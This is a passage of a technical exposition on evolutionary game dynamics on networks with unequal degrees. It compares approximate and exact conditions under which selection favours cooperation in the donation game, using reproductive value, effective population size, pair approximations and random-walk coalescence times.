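In the two-degree example, a mutant with ten neighbours takes over the population with probability 10/600 = 1/60, and a mutant with two neighbours does so with probability 2/600 = 1/300. Half the positions have ten neighbours and half have two, so the average probability is 1/100, the same as in a well-mixed population of the same size.

The formula is the same for an A mutant among B players and a B mutant among A players. A well-connected position therefore helps whichever strategy occupies it, and without selection it gives cooperation no advantage over defection.

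For a group of mutants, the individual chances add up. Five players with ten neighbours each have a combined chance of 1/12, the same as 25 players with two neighbours each. Maciejewski (2013) points out in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations* that the group's chance is the same whether its members are clustered or scattered. In the donation game, by contrast, the arrangement of the first cooperators can change the critical ratio.

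On some networks, a single player's strategy has a large chance of taking over. In a star, one hub is linked to all the other players, who have no links to each other. With 100 outer players, the hub holds 100 of the 200 link ends, so its strategy has a 1/2 chance of taking over, and each outer player's strategy has a 1/200 chance. If the outer players also form a ring, the network is a wheel, and Maciejewski calculates that the hub's chance is 1/4 however large the wheel is. Sood and colleagues give another example, in which everyone in one group is linked to everyone in the other and nobody is linked to members of their own group. If one group starts with A and the other with B, each strategy has a 1/2 chance of taking over, even if the groups have 5 and 95 members, because each group holds 475 link ends.

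### Offspring and where they land

Well-connected players get more opportunities to reproduce, although they live no longer than others on average. A player can reproduce only when a neighbour dies, and every player has the same chance of dying, 1/N per step. A player with ten neighbours is therefore a candidate parent five times as often as a player with two.

The chance of filling a vacancy also depends on how many neighbours the dead player had. If it had l neighbours, each fills the place with chance 1/l. When the degrees of linked players are uncorrelated, the average of 1/l over link ends is 1/m1, so a player with k neighbours has on average k/m1 offspring in its lifetime. In the two-degree example, a player with ten neighbours has about 1.67 offspring on average, and a player with two has about 0.33.

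The number of offspring a player has does not, in general, determine how likely its strategy is to take over, because some offspring land in better positions than others. The smallest example is a line of three players. Maciejewski and colleagues note that in one step the centre replaces one of the ends with probability 2/3, and each end replaces the centre with probability 1/6. The centre therefore has four times as many offspring as an end. But the centre has two links and each end has one, so the centre's strategy is only twice as likely to take over as an end's. The ratio is two rather than four because the centre's offspring always land at an end, where a strategy is less likely to spread, while an end's offspring always land in the centre.

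Reproductive value takes both effects into account. It measures an individual's expected contribution to the distant future of the population when selection is absent. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) gives the example of a sterile worker in an insect colony, which has a reproductive value of zero. R. A. Fisher introduced the idea in 1930 to compare females of different ages, and Maciejewski brought it into the study of evolution on networks.

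To calculate these values, we require that what a position loses through death equals what it gains through births, with each birth counted at the value of the place where the offspring lands. If player i has value V_i and degree k_i, then

1/N × V_i = sum over i's neighbours j of [1/N × 1/k_j × V_j].

Setting every player's value equal to its degree solves the equation, because each of the k_i terms on the right becomes 1/N. On the three-player line, the centre has value 2 and each end has value 1. Per step, the centre produces on average 2/3 of an offspring worth 1 each, and an end player produces 1/6 of an offspring worth 2 each. The totals are 2/3 and 1/3, which have the same two-to-one ratio as the players' values.

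A player's share of the total reproductive value is its neutral fixation probability. In *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, McAvoy and Allen (2019) use the same relation for networks whose links differ in strength, replacing a player's degree with the summed strength of its links. The relation also holds under birth-death updating, but reproductive value is then proportional to 1/k, so players with fewer links have higher neutral fixation probabilities.

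### A smaller effective population

Unequal degrees also make the population behave as if it were smaller. In the two-degree example, all the well-connected players start out following A. When a player dies, the chance that an A player takes its place is about ω, whatever the dead player's degree. A's share of each group therefore moves towards ω, which is 5/6 (83 percent) here, and the gap between its share and ω shrinks to 37 percent of its size every N steps. After 100 steps, A's expected share is about 89 percent among players with ten neighbours and 53 percent among players with two, or 71 percent overall.

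This phase is short. Sood and colleagues simulated the voter model on a random network of 200,000 players with a few very large hubs. Players of above-average degree started with one opinion, and everyone else started with the other. The initial adjustment took 1.78 rounds of N steps each, while agreement on one opinion took 1,742 rounds.

Once the groups have the same share of A, only chance moves ω, and the size of each random jump depends on who died. A switch by a player with k neighbours changes ω by k/(N m1). The dead player and its replacement have different strategies with probability of about 2ω(1 − ω), so the variance of the change in one step is approximately

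2ω(1 − ω) × m2/(N² m1²).

If all degrees were equal, m2 would equal m1² and the variance would be 2ω(1 − ω)/N². Unequal degrees multiply it by m2/m1². Over a round of N steps, the variance is the same as in a population of equal degrees with

N_eff = N m1²/m2

players, which is the effective population size. In the two-degree example it is 100 × 36/52, or about 69. By Sood and colleagues' formula, a population split evenly between two opinions takes about 4,800 steps to reach agreement in this network, compared with about 6,900 if all degrees were equal.

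The derivation treats the neighbours of a vacant place as random draws from the link ends, so it leaves out the clustering of like strategies, which slows random change on sparse networks even when degrees are equal. It also assumes that the degrees of linked players are uncorrelated, though this seems to matter less. When Sood and colleagues simulated networks with correlated degrees, the times to agreement were within 15 percent of those on uncorrelated networks.

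The effective size N_eff can be far below N if a few players have very many neighbours. If the share of players with degree k falls off as k^(−2.5), a typical choice for a scale-free network, N_eff grows only as N^(2/3), so a thousandfold increase in the population raises it about a hundredfold.

### Chance against selection

Antal, Redner and Sood (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, worked out what this does to a mutant with an advantage. Their mutant has a constant fitness advantage s, which does not depend on its neighbours' strategies, so there is no game. They apply the advantage at death, by making the mutant type less likely to be replaced, but for small s this gives the same average push to ω as an advantage in competing for vacancies. From an initial value ω, the mutant type takes over with probability of approximately

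(1 − e^(−s N_eff ω)) / (1 − e^(−s N_eff)).

This is the usual formula for a well-mixed population, with N_eff replacing N and ω replacing the plain share. The balance between selection and chance depends on s × N_eff. With s = 0.01 in the two-degree example, a mutant has about a 2.3 percent chance of taking over if it starts with ten neighbours and 0.46 percent if it starts with two. The average over positions is about 1.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent on a network of 100 players with equal degrees. Without selection both averages would be 1 percent, so unequal degrees remove about a third of the benefit of being fitter.

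If s is small but well above 1/N_eff, the formula reduces to s × k × m1/m2. The mutant's chance of taking over is still proportional to its degree. Averaged over positions, the chance is s × m1²/m2, compared with s when degrees are equal. Antal and colleagues call such a network "an inhospitable environment for a mutant". A mutant in a random place usually has few neighbours, and better-connected residents tend to replace it before it can spread. Their simulations on scale-free networks of 1,000 players with a mean degree of 8 agreed closely with the formula.

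Unequal degrees weaken selection in the donation game too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, measure the spread of degrees by the variance divided by m1², which is 16/36, or 0.44, in the two-degree example. N_eff is N divided by one plus this number. In their simulations of random and scale-free networks, a cooperator's fixation probability moved closer to its neutral value as the spread increased. This happened at every benefit-to-cost ratio they tried, whether selection favored or opposed the cooperator.

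### What to compare a mutant with

Li and colleagues also tested the neutral formula. With δ = 0, they placed a single cooperator on random and scale-free networks with three different mean degrees and counted how often cooperation took over. As predicted, the chance of takeover was proportional to the cooperator's number of neighbours.

This affects how to interpret simulations that start from one mutant. Suppose that in the two-degree example a cooperator with ten neighbours takes over in 1.5 percent of runs. That is more than 1/N, but it would have taken over in 1.67 percent without selection, so the game lowers its chances. If a cooperator with two neighbours takes over in 0.4 percent of runs, that is far below 1/N but above its neutral value of 0.33 percent, so the game raises its chances. Maciejewski therefore proposes comparing each mutant with the neutral value for its own position.

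On a network of unequal degrees, 1/N still works as the neutral benchmark for mutants placed uniformly at random. Li and colleagues conclude that it cannot serve as the test unless it is adjusted for the mutant's degree, which is right for a mutant in a known position. McAvoy and Allen show that for any other placement the benchmark is the average reproductive value of the places where mutants appear, as a share of the total. If a simulation places each mutant by picking a random link and then one of its ends, five in six mutants start with ten neighbours in the two-degree example. The average neutral chance across all mutants is then 5/6 × 1/60 + 1/6 × 1/300, or 1.44 percent, which is exactly 1/N_eff. Measured against 1/N, a strategy with no advantage would appear 44 percent more successful than chance.

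## Mean-field equations for a network of unequal degrees

A mean-field equation replaces each player's particular neighbours with an average over the network. When degrees vary, the simplest version keeps each player's degree and ignores the rest of its position in the network. Cimini (2017), in *Evolutionary network games*, calls this the heterogeneous mean-field technique, which groups players by degree and tracks the share of cooperators in each group. The two-degree example then needs only two numbers, the share of A among players with two neighbours and the share among players with ten, instead of 2^100 states.

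### One equation for each degree

Let p(k) be the share of players who have degree k, and let x_k be the share of A among them. The degree-weighted frequency of A is then

ω = [sum over k of k × p(k) × x_k] / m1.

The derivation assumes that the degrees of linked players are uncorrelated and that a player's strategy is independent of its neighbours' strategies. Each neighbour of a vacant place therefore plays A with probability ω, regardless of which player died.

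Suppose first that payoff has no effect. An A player then fills any vacancy with chance ω. Each player dies once per round of N steps on average, so x_k changes at the rate ω − x_k. Payoff adds the small correction from the single death-birth step: δ, times the share of A among the vacancy's neighbours, times the share of B, times the payoff gap. For a random sample of k neighbours, the product of the two shares averages (1 − 1/k) × ω(1 − ω). The factor 1 − 1/k is there because a small group of neighbours often all play the same strategy, and then payoff makes no difference. Measured in rounds, the rate equation for each degree is

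dx_k/dt = ω − x_k + δ × (1 − 1/k) × ω(1 − ω) × G,

where G is the mean payoff of the A players around a vacancy minus that of the B players there.

Antal and colleagues derived equations of this kind for a mutant with a constant advantage, and the same two time scales appear here. The term ω − x_k pulls every degree class towards ω within a few rounds, while ω itself needs about 1/δ rounds to move noticeably. To find how ω moves, multiply each equation by k × p(k)/m1 and add them up. The terms ω − x_k cancel, because the weighted average of the x_k is ω by definition, and the weighted average of 1 − 1/k is 1 − 1/m1. What remains is

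dω/dt = δ × (1 − 1/m1) × ω(1 − ω) × G.

With averaged payoffs, an A player earns Rω + S(1 − ω) on average and a B player earns Tω + P(1 − ω), whatever their degrees. So G = (R − T)ω + (S − P)(1 − ω), which is the bracketed term of the well-mixed replicator equation with ω in place of x. The constant 1 − 1/m1 affects only the speed and has the same value on a network where everyone has degree m1, so making the degrees unequal does not change the dynamics, including their speed.

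With accumulated payoffs, a player with l neighbours earns l times as much as with averaged payoffs. The players around a vacancy have m2/m1 neighbours on average, and once the x_k have all reached ω, this is true of both A and B players. G is then m2/m1 times as large as with averaged payoffs, so its sign at each ω and the point where it is zero don't change. In the donation game with c = 1 and δ = 0.01, starting from ω = 1/2 in the two-degree example, cooperation falls by about 0.2 percentage points per round with averaged payoffs and 1.8 with accumulated payoffs. If everyone had six neighbours, it would fall by 0.2 and 1.25 points.

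These numbers do not depend on the benefit b, just as in a well-mixed population. An equation based only on degrees therefore fails to reproduce even the rule b/c > k for equal degrees. Under weak selection, any shift in the outcome must come from correlations between linked players, which the derivation assumed to be absent.

*Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* covers games played in groups, under a different updating rule, and has a similar result. 

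This 2020 paper shows that the equation for the uniform case still holds when some players belong to many more groups than others, provided that players' neighbourhoods are equivalent. Degree classes can matter under other rules. In Cimini's coordination game, cooperating reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount but adds a small gain for each cooperating neighbour. However small that gain is, a player with enough neighbours does better by cooperating, so some cooperation always persists on infinitely large scale-free networks. But Cimini's players take their own payoff into account when they switch strategies, whereas death-birth updating does not depend on the payoff of the player who gives up its strategy.

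### Adding linked pairs

Li and colleagues keep ω as the state variable and add the pair probabilities q(A|A) and q(A|B), which they assume are the same for players of every degree. Their calculation follows the one for equal degrees, except that the degree of the player who dies varies.

Take the balance of A–A links first, with δ = 0. For each death, the gains and losses are those found for equal degrees, with k as the dead player's degree. Every place is equally likely to fall vacant, and the chance that a vacancy changes strategy does not depend on its degree. The average of k over these events is therefore m1, and the balance gives

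q(A|A) − q(A|B) = 1/(m1 − 1).

In the two-degree example, the probability that a neighbour plays A is 0.2 higher for an A player than for a B player. Sarkar (2018) writes out this step and the next in *Moran-evolution of cooperation*, while extending the method to any two-strategy game.

Sarkar next compares the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector competing for a vacancy, giving each of them m1 partners. As with equal degrees, the cooperator has one more helper than the defector but loses c for each partner, so its accumulated payoff exceeds the defector's by b − m1 × c.

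For the diffusion step we need the average change in ω per death and its variance. The average change is

δ × (m1 − 2)/((m1 − 1)N) × ω(1 − ω) × (b − m1 × c),

which is the expression for equal degrees with m1 in place of k. The variance is

2(m1 − 2)/((m1 − 1)N²) × (m2/m1²) × ω(1 − ω).

The extra factor m2/m1² is the same as without selection. Solving for the chance of fixation as before gives, for small δ,

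φ(ω) ≈ ω + (N_eff × δ/2) × ω(1 − ω) × (b − m1 × c),

where N_eff is the effective population size, N m1²/m2.

Selection thus favours cooperation if b/c is greater than m1, wherever the first cooperator starts. The spread of degrees leaves this threshold unchanged but weakens selection on both sides of it by the factor m1²/m2, which is 0.69 in the two-degree example. With b = 7, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a cooperator placed at random in that network has a 1.034 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1.050 percent if all 100 players had six neighbours.

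For selection to count as weak, Li and colleagues require the payoff of the best-connected player to be small compared with baseline fitness. This condition is hard to meet when payoffs accumulate across neighbours. For example, a cooperator with 1,000 defecting neighbours and c = 1 loses its entire baseline fitness at δ = 0.001.

Sarkar presents his equation for general games as an improvement on the replicator equation on graphs. His equation also allows players to move at random, but without that movement the two equations agree term by term once m1 replaces k and ω replaces x. The derivation therefore supports Ohtsuki and Nowak's conjecture about unequal degrees, if competitors for a vacancy do have m1 partners each.

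### Competitors with more than the mean number of neighbours

In the two-degree example, the neighbours of a vacant place have 8.67 neighbours on average, whereas m1 is 6. *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (Konno, 2010) bases its derivation on this difference. In its approximation, a randomly chosen player has degree m1, and the player's neighbours and their neighbours all have degree m2/m1.

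This leaves four quantities to follow. Two are the share of A among typical players and the share among typical neighbours. The others are pair probabilities, one for the link between a typical player and its neighbour and one for the link between two neighbours. Under weak selection the pair probabilities settle quickly, as they do when degrees are equal. The excess chance of meeting one's own strategy becomes 1/(m1 − 1) on a link from a typical player and

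1/(m2/m1 − 1)

on a link between two typical neighbours. The competitors for a vacancy are typical neighbours, and they earn their payoffs mostly from other typical neighbours, so their contest depends on the smaller excess. In the two-degree example it is 1/7.67, or about 0.13.

A competing cooperator has 7.67 partners besides the dead player. Multiplying by 0.13 gives one extra helper again, but now the cooperator pays for 8.67 acts of help. It leads by b − (m2/m1) × c, and selection favours cooperation if

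b/c > m2/m1.

Since m2/m1 equals m1 plus the variance of the degrees divided by m1, a network with a given mean degree favors cooperation most when all its degrees are equal. On a random network in which every pair of players is equally likely to be linked, the variance of the degrees is about equal to their mean, so the threshold is about m1 + 1.

Konno's formula for the fixation probability contains the number of players whose degree is exactly m1, which is zero in the two-degree example. His averaged picture gives every randomly chosen player that degree, so the natural choice is to use N for this number. With b = 7, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator then has about a 0.92 percent chance of fixation. Under Konno's formula, selection opposes cooperation at b/c = 7, whereas under Li and colleagues' formula selection favours it. The two theories disagree in this way for every b/c between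 6 and 8.67.

### Where the two derivations part

Both derivations use accumulated payoffs, the same update rule and the same diffusion argument. They differ in the degree they assign to the competitors, which affects both the number of partners a competitor pays a cost for and the clustering among those partners. The table separates these two effects for the two-degree example, and its last column changes only the number of partners.

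| | Degree m1 for all | Degree m2/m1 for competitors | Degree m2/m1, clustering as for m1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners of each competitor | 6 | 8.67 | 8.67 |
| Excess chance that a partner cooperates | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Extra helpers of a cooperator | 1 | 1 | 1.53 |
| Cost a cooperator pays | 6c | 8.67c | 8.67c |
| Critical ratio | 6 | 8.67 | 5.65 |

Konno is right about the number of partners in uncorrelated networks. However, correcting that number alone lowers the critical ratio below 6, because a cooperator with more partners also has more extra helpers. Konno's higher threshold depends on weaker clustering, an excess of 0.13, which he gets by balancing A–A links at places of degree 8.67. But deaths occur equally often at all places, and balancing the links over the whole network gives an excess of 0.20. The value 0.13 could hold for links between well-connected players, but it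 cannot be the average over all links.

The actual excess probably varies with degree. Just after a birth, the parent makes up half the neighbourhood of a player with two neighbours, but only a tenth of the neighbourhood of a player with ten. Players with fewer neighbours should therefore be more like their neighbours. To find the average help a competitor receives, one would multiply each competitor's number of partners by the excess for its degree, and then average the products. Both derivations instead average the two quantities separately and multiply the averages.

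For the same reason, neither threshold depends on whether players sum or average their payoffs. If every competitor has the same degree, averaging divides all their payoffs by the same number. On a real network, a cooperator with two neighbours may compete against a defector with ten, and the choice between summing and averaging can then determine which of them has the higher payoff.

Li and colleagues call Konno's condition "a more accurate approximation" than the original rule, but they arrive at m1 themselves and do not explain the discrepancy.

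### An earlier version, with birth first

Morita (2008) included the neighbour degree in a pair approximation before Konno's paper did. *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* studied birth-death updating with averaged payoffs. It also let neighbouring players swap places in a fraction q of the steps, with q measuring mobility. Like Li and colleagues, Morita assumed that strategy shares and pair probabilities are the same at every degree.

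Under birth-death updating, the parent's offspring replaces a random neighbour, whose average degree is m2/m1. With no swapping, the balance of A–A links gives an excess of 1/(m2/m1 − 1), the expression Konno uses for competitors. This expression suits Morita's rule better than Konno's, because death-birth updating replaces a player chosen at random from the whole network.

Morita shows that a wider spread of degrees has the same effect on clustering as more mobility. If players never swap, the equivalent fraction of swaps is

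q′ = (m2 − m1²) / (m2 + m1² − 2m1).

In the two-degree example, q′ is 16/76, or 0.21. The unequal degrees weaken clustering as much as making about one step in five a swap would in a network where everyone has six neighbours. On scale-free networks where m2 grows without limit, q′ approaches 1 and the population behaves as if well mixed.

Morita tested the method on networks of 10,000 players in games where each strategy does better when rare, with a selection strength of 0.5, which is far from weak. The predicted share of A agreed well with simulations on random networks but poorly with those on scale-free networks, where he traced most of the error to the assumption that pair probabilities do not depend on degree. In a simulation with a mean degree of 4, the share of A was nearly the same at every degree, but players with few neighbours were more likely to share a strategy with them. One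 would expect this because a player's parent makes up a larger share of a small neighbourhood. However, the simulation used the other order of events, so it is only indirect evidence about death-birth updating.

### What the simulations can distinguish

Konno simulated the death-birth rule itself, placing one cooperator on random networks of 600 or 700 players with mean degrees of 6, 10 and 14. The simulations used δ between 0.004 and 0.007 and recorded how often cooperation took over at different values of b/c. Each time, the fixation probability rose above 1/N when b/c was close to m2/m1.

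On these networks, though, m2/m1 is only 1 more than m1, so the test must distinguish a threshold of 6 from 7, 10 from 11, and 14 from 15. Finite population size accounts for part of that gap. For equal degrees, the exact critical ratio k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) is 6.1 for 600 players with six neighbours, 10.3 for 600 with ten, and 14.5 for 700 with fourteen. At a mean degree of 14, the usual correction for population size would therefore move a threshold of m1 about halfway to Konno's value.

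Konno also used scale-free networks with 600 players and mean degrees from 6 to 20, and again found a good fit. At a mean degree of 10, cooperation took over more often on the random network than on the scale-free one at every ratio he tried. This supports the claim that a wider spread of degrees is bad for cooperation. But the share of players with degree k fell off as k^(−7.5) on these scale-free networks, while he regards exponents between 2 and 3 as typical. At 7.5, very large hubs are rare and m2 stays finite as the network grows.

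Li and colleagues' simulations with wider and wider spreads of degrees test the weakening of selection but do not locate the threshold.

In Ohtsuki and colleagues' original simulations, cooperation took over less often on scale-free networks than the rule b/c > m1 would suggest. Konno takes this as support for the higher threshold. Li and colleagues argue instead that selection has less effect when degrees vary widely, so chance distorts the results more and a reliable estimate needs more runs; they used ten times as many. They also argue that δ was too large for a network with hubs, because a cooperator with many neighbours gives up so much payoff that it rarely survives.

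Their first reason can explain results that are noisy or close to 1/N, but weaker selection does not push a fixation probability below 1/N when b/c is above the threshold. Their second reason could explain a probability below 1/N. More recent calculations fit Konno's ordering of the networks. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, scale-free networks have the highest critical ratio of four network types and lattices the lowest when all players update equally often.

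### Scale-free networks of growing size

The theories differ most when m2 grows without limit. Suppose that every player has at least two neighbours and that the share with degree k falls off as k^(−2.5). In a population of N players, the largest degree is then typically about 2 × N^(2/3). Treating degree as a continuous quantity gives these approximate values:

| Players | Largest degree | m1 | m2/m1 | Factor m1²/m2 |
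|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.4 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 5.9 | 200 | 0.03 |

Under Konno's condition, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 25 is high enough for selection to favour cooperation in a network of a thousand players, but far too low in a network of a million. Selection never favours cooperation in an infinite network of this kind. Konno suggests that cooperation can still evolve on real scale-free networks if their populations are small, because m2/m1 is then moderate.

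A ratio of 25 satisfies Li and colleagues' condition at either size. But the effect of selection shrinks with m1²/m2. For a cooperator placed at random, the game contributes about (δ/2) × (m1²/m2) × (b − m1 × c) to the fixation probability, which approaches zero as the network grows, even at a fixed δ. δ must also get smaller as the hubs grow, to meet the condition on the best-connected player's payoff. In both theories, cooperation therefore gains little from selection on very large scale-free networks, but selection opposes cooperation only in Konno's.

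The assumption of uncorrelated degrees, which both theories share, also fits networks like these poorly. If link ends join at random, two players with degrees k and l have kl/(N m1) links between them on average. About three players in the network of 1,000 have 100 neighbours or more. For two players with 100 neighbours each, the formula gives 1.9 links, but they can have at most one. Hubs must therefore link to players with few neighbours more often than random pairing implies, so the neighbours of a hub and those of a poorly connected player differ in average degree.

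### Correlated degrees, loops and finite size

Both formulas can fail badly when degrees are correlated, as on a star. With one hub and 100 outer players, m1 is about 2 and m2/m1 is 50.5, so both give a finite threshold. But when an outer player dies, the hub is its only neighbour and fills the place without competition. When the hub dies, the outer players compete for its place. The hub was their only partner, so they all received the same benefit whether or not it cooperated, and the cooperators' payoffs are lower than the defectors' by c. No benefit is therefore large enough for selection to favour cooperators.

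Both derivations also inherit pair approximation's neglect of loops. Morita worked out a correction for triangles, under birth-death updating on networks of equal degree k. If C is the chance that two neighbours of the same player are linked, and players never swap places, the triangles have the same effect as reducing the number of neighbours from k to

k − C(k − 1).

With k = 4 and C = 0.3, players behave as if they had 3.1 neighbours. His simulations agreed with the correction except at high values of C, where he suspected that loops of four or more players also mattered. He treated triangles and unequal degrees separately, although many social networks have both.

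Neither m1 nor m2/m1 includes the population size. In a network of 100 players who all have six neighbours, the exact critical ratio is 6.68 rather than 6. Finite size alone therefore raises the threshold by 0.68, which is about a quarter of the gap between 6 and 8.67, the two values in dispute for the two-degree example.

Including N in the formula would still not be enough, because networks with the same degrees can have their links arranged differently. Allen and colleagues calculated exact thresholds for averaged payoffs and found six-player networks with the same degrees (3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1) but different critical ratios.

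## The exact threshold from random walks

The approximations based on linked pairs put the critical ratio of the two-degree example at either 6 or 8.67. Allen and colleagues derived a formula that gives the exact critical ratio under weak selection for any connected network when payoffs are averaged. To use it, we only need to know how long random walks on the network take to meet.

### Tracing strategies backwards

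When δ is zero, each player inherited its strategy from a parent in a neighbouring place, and every neighbour was equally likely to be that parent. The parent inherited its strategy in the same way, so a line of ancestors traced back through time is a random walk that moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour.

To compare two players, we start one walker at each. All places fall vacant equally often, so each walker is equally likely to make the next move. If the walkers meet, the players have a common ancestor at that place. If that ancestor lived after the first mutant appeared, the players have the same strategy.

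The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of moves, counting both walkers, until walkers from i and j meet. It is zero if i and j are the same place. Otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½ × (average of τ_kj over the neighbours k of i) + ½ × (average of τ_ik over the neighbours k of j).

The 1 counts the next move, and the two averages are the expected times remaining after it, one for each walker that could make the move. Each pair of players has one such equation, and on a connected network the equations have exactly one solution.

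Four players in a line, numbered 1 to 4, make a small example. By symmetry there are only four different times to find:

- τ_12 = 1 + ¼τ_13
- τ_23 = 1 + ½τ_13
- τ_13 = 1 + ½τ_23 + ¼τ_12 + ¼τ_14
- τ_14 = 1 + τ_13

In the first equation, the walkers meet on the next move unless the one at 2 moves to 3, which happens with probability ¼. The solution is τ_12 = 15/7, τ_23 = 23/7, τ_13 = 32/7 and τ_14 = 39/7.

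Allen and colleagues prove that, if one mutant starts in a random place and payoff has no effect, τ_ij is also the expected number of death-birth steps during which i and j have different strategies. On the line, an end player and its neighbour differ for about 2.1 steps on average, and the two middle players differ for about 3.3. Coalescence times therefore measure clustering exactly for each pair of players, whereas the earlier derivations used one average for the whole network.

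### From meeting times to a threshold

Players who compete for a vacancy are two links apart, so a two-step random walk from a player leads to a rival or back to the player.

Selection favours cooperation if cooperators earn more than these rivals over the whole history from the first mutant to fixation. For small δ, we can work this out from a history in which payoff has no effect. Let T be the expected length of that history, and let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk that starts at a random link end. Players n steps apart have the same strategy for T − t_n steps on average. The comparison has four parts:

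- The cooperator pays its own cost throughout, c × T.
- Its neighbours are one step away, and their help is worth b × (T − t1).
- A rival two steps away pays c × (T − t2).
- The rival's neighbours are three steps away from the cooperator, and their help to the rival is worth b × (T − t3).

The cooperator does better if −cT + b(T − t1) is greater than −c(T − t2) + b(T − t3). T cancels, which leaves b(t3 − t1) > c × t2. If t3 is greater than t1, the critical ratio is

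(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1).

The fixation probability of a cooperator in a random place is approximately

1/N + δ/(2N) × [b(t3 − t1) − c × t2].

On the line of four, t1 is 53/21, t2 is 32/21 and t3 is 61/21, so the critical ratio is 32/8 = 4. t2 is smaller than t1 because a two-step walk often returns to its starting point, where the coalescence time is zero.

These returns determine most of the threshold. Let p_i be the chance that a two-step walk from player i ends at i. It equals the chance that a neighbour chosen at random by i would choose i in return, or the average of 1/k over i's neighbours. Let τ_i be the expected time for two walks that both start at i to meet again, and let π_i be i's share of all link ends. Then

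(b/c)* = [sum of π_i τ_i − 2] / [sum of π_i τ_i p_i − 2].

If everyone has k neighbours, every τ_i equals N and every p_i equals 1/k, so the threshold becomes Chen's exact formula k(N − 2)/(N − 2k). On large networks where each π_i is tiny compared with p_i, both 2s become negligible and the threshold approaches 1/p̄, where p̄ is a weighted average of the p_i. Cooperation does best when players tend to choose neighbours who are likely to choose them back.

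The formula is exact only as δ approaches zero. To test it at a larger value, Allen and colleagues simulated four kinds of uneven network with 100 players, setting δ = 0.025 and c = 1 and running each setting half a million times. The fixation probability crossed 1/N very close to the predicted ratio. At these values, cooperating reduces a player's fitness by 2.5 percent of baseline, about the reduction measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast.

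### Negative and infinite thresholds, and other games

If t3 is less than t1, players three steps away agree with a cooperator more often than its own neighbours do. Its rivals then receive more help than it does, and a larger benefit puts it further behind them. The critical ratio is negative, and selection can favour spite but never cooperation. If t3 equals t1, the help cancels out and only the cost remains. The critical ratio is then infinite, and selection favours neither cooperation nor spite. With three or more players, the critical ratio (b/c)* always lies above 1 or below −1.

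The same number decides which strategy does better in any other two-strategy game. For weak selection, ρA is greater than ρB if

σR + S > T + σP,

where the structure coefficient σ depends on the network but not on the payoffs. Because σ is the same for every game, the donation game is enough to find it. Its payoffs turn the condition into (σ − 1)b > (σ + 1)c, and therefore

σ = [(b/c)* + 1] / [(b/c)* − 1] = (t2 + t3 − t1) / (t1 + t2 − t3).

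A larger σ gives more weight to what players earn against their own strategy. In the earlier coordination game, two A players get a each, two B players get 2 each, and in a mixed pair A gets 0 and B gets 1. Selection favours A over B if a exceeds 2 + 1/σ.

| Network | (b/c)* | σ | a must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, everyone has 3 neighbours | 3 | 2 | 2.50 |
| Line of 4 players | 4 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
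| Star | infinite | 1 | 3.00 |
| Complete network of 100 players | −99 | 0.98 | 3.02 |

A network that always favours defection in the donation game can therefore still favour the better convention in a coordination game, if that convention is better by a wide enough margin.

The condition with σ compares ρA with ρB. For a general game, comparing ρA with 1/N also requires the meeting times of three random walks. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that includes them. The extra term has the factor R − S − T + P, which is zero in the donation game, so the meeting times of pairs of walks were enough above.

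### Stars, alone and joined

On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the outer players. Every walk of odd length has the hub at one end and a random outer player at the other, so t3 equals t1 and the critical ratio is infinite. This agrees with the direct argument in the previous section that no benefit is large enough.

Joining two stars by a link between their hubs changes the outcome. Suppose one star consists of cooperators and the other of defectors, each with many outer players. If the defecting hub dies, its outer players compete to replace it with the cooperating hub. They have earned nothing, while the cooperating hub has earned almost b − c. If the cooperating hub dies instead, its outer players have earned b − c and the defecting hub almost nothing. In both cases the cooperators are ahead by nearly b − c. Defectors still have the advantage inside a mixed star, but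 competition between the two stars now also affects which strategy wins.

The formula shows how the two effects balance. With very many outer players, each hub holds a quarter of the link ends. Two walks that start together at a hub take 8 moves on average to meet again, and two that start at an outer player take 6. A two-step walk from a hub almost always returns to it, and one from an outer player almost never does. The critical ratio is therefore

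(½ × 8 + ½ × 6 − 2) / (½ × 8 × 1 + ½ × 6 × 0 − 2) = 5/2.

For finite stars the ratio is higher. With one outer player each, the joined stars form the line of four, and the ratio is 4. It falls to 2.67 with 10 outer players each and to 2.52 with 100. The neighbour degree in the largest of these networks is about 51, so it does not predict the threshold.

If m large stars have all their hubs linked to one another, the critical ratio is

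(3m − 1) / (2m − 2).

The threshold is 2 for three stars and 1.61 for ten, and it approaches 3/2 as the number of stars grows. These networks have a mean degree close to 2, because nearly all their links join an outer player to a hub. The threshold can therefore lie below the mean degree, which never happens when all degrees are equal.

Other ways of connecting the outer players help much less. Linking them in pairs around a single hub makes a network shaped like a ceiling fan, whose critical ratio approaches 8 although its mean degree is 3.

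### Random, small and real networks

Stars are extreme cases, so Allen and colleagues also calculated the exact threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated by ten different methods. About 71 percent had a positive critical ratio, which means that selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. On the rest, selection never favours it. As the mean degree rose, it became harder for selection to favour cooperation, and eventually impossible.

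Every positive ratio in this survey was above the network's mean degree, but networks with the same mean degree often had very different thresholds. The average degree of a random player's neighbours approximated the threshold reasonably well for many networks, but thresholds still varied widely around it. This average equals m2/m1 only when the degrees of linked players are uncorrelated. The survey is therefore not a clean test of Konno's condition, which also assumes accumulated payoffs.

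The critical ratio also depends on how the links are arranged. The only two connected six-player networks with degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 both have a centre with three branches. If the branches contain one, two and two players, solving the equations gives a critical ratio of about 3.02. If they contain one, one and three players, the ratio is about 3.11.

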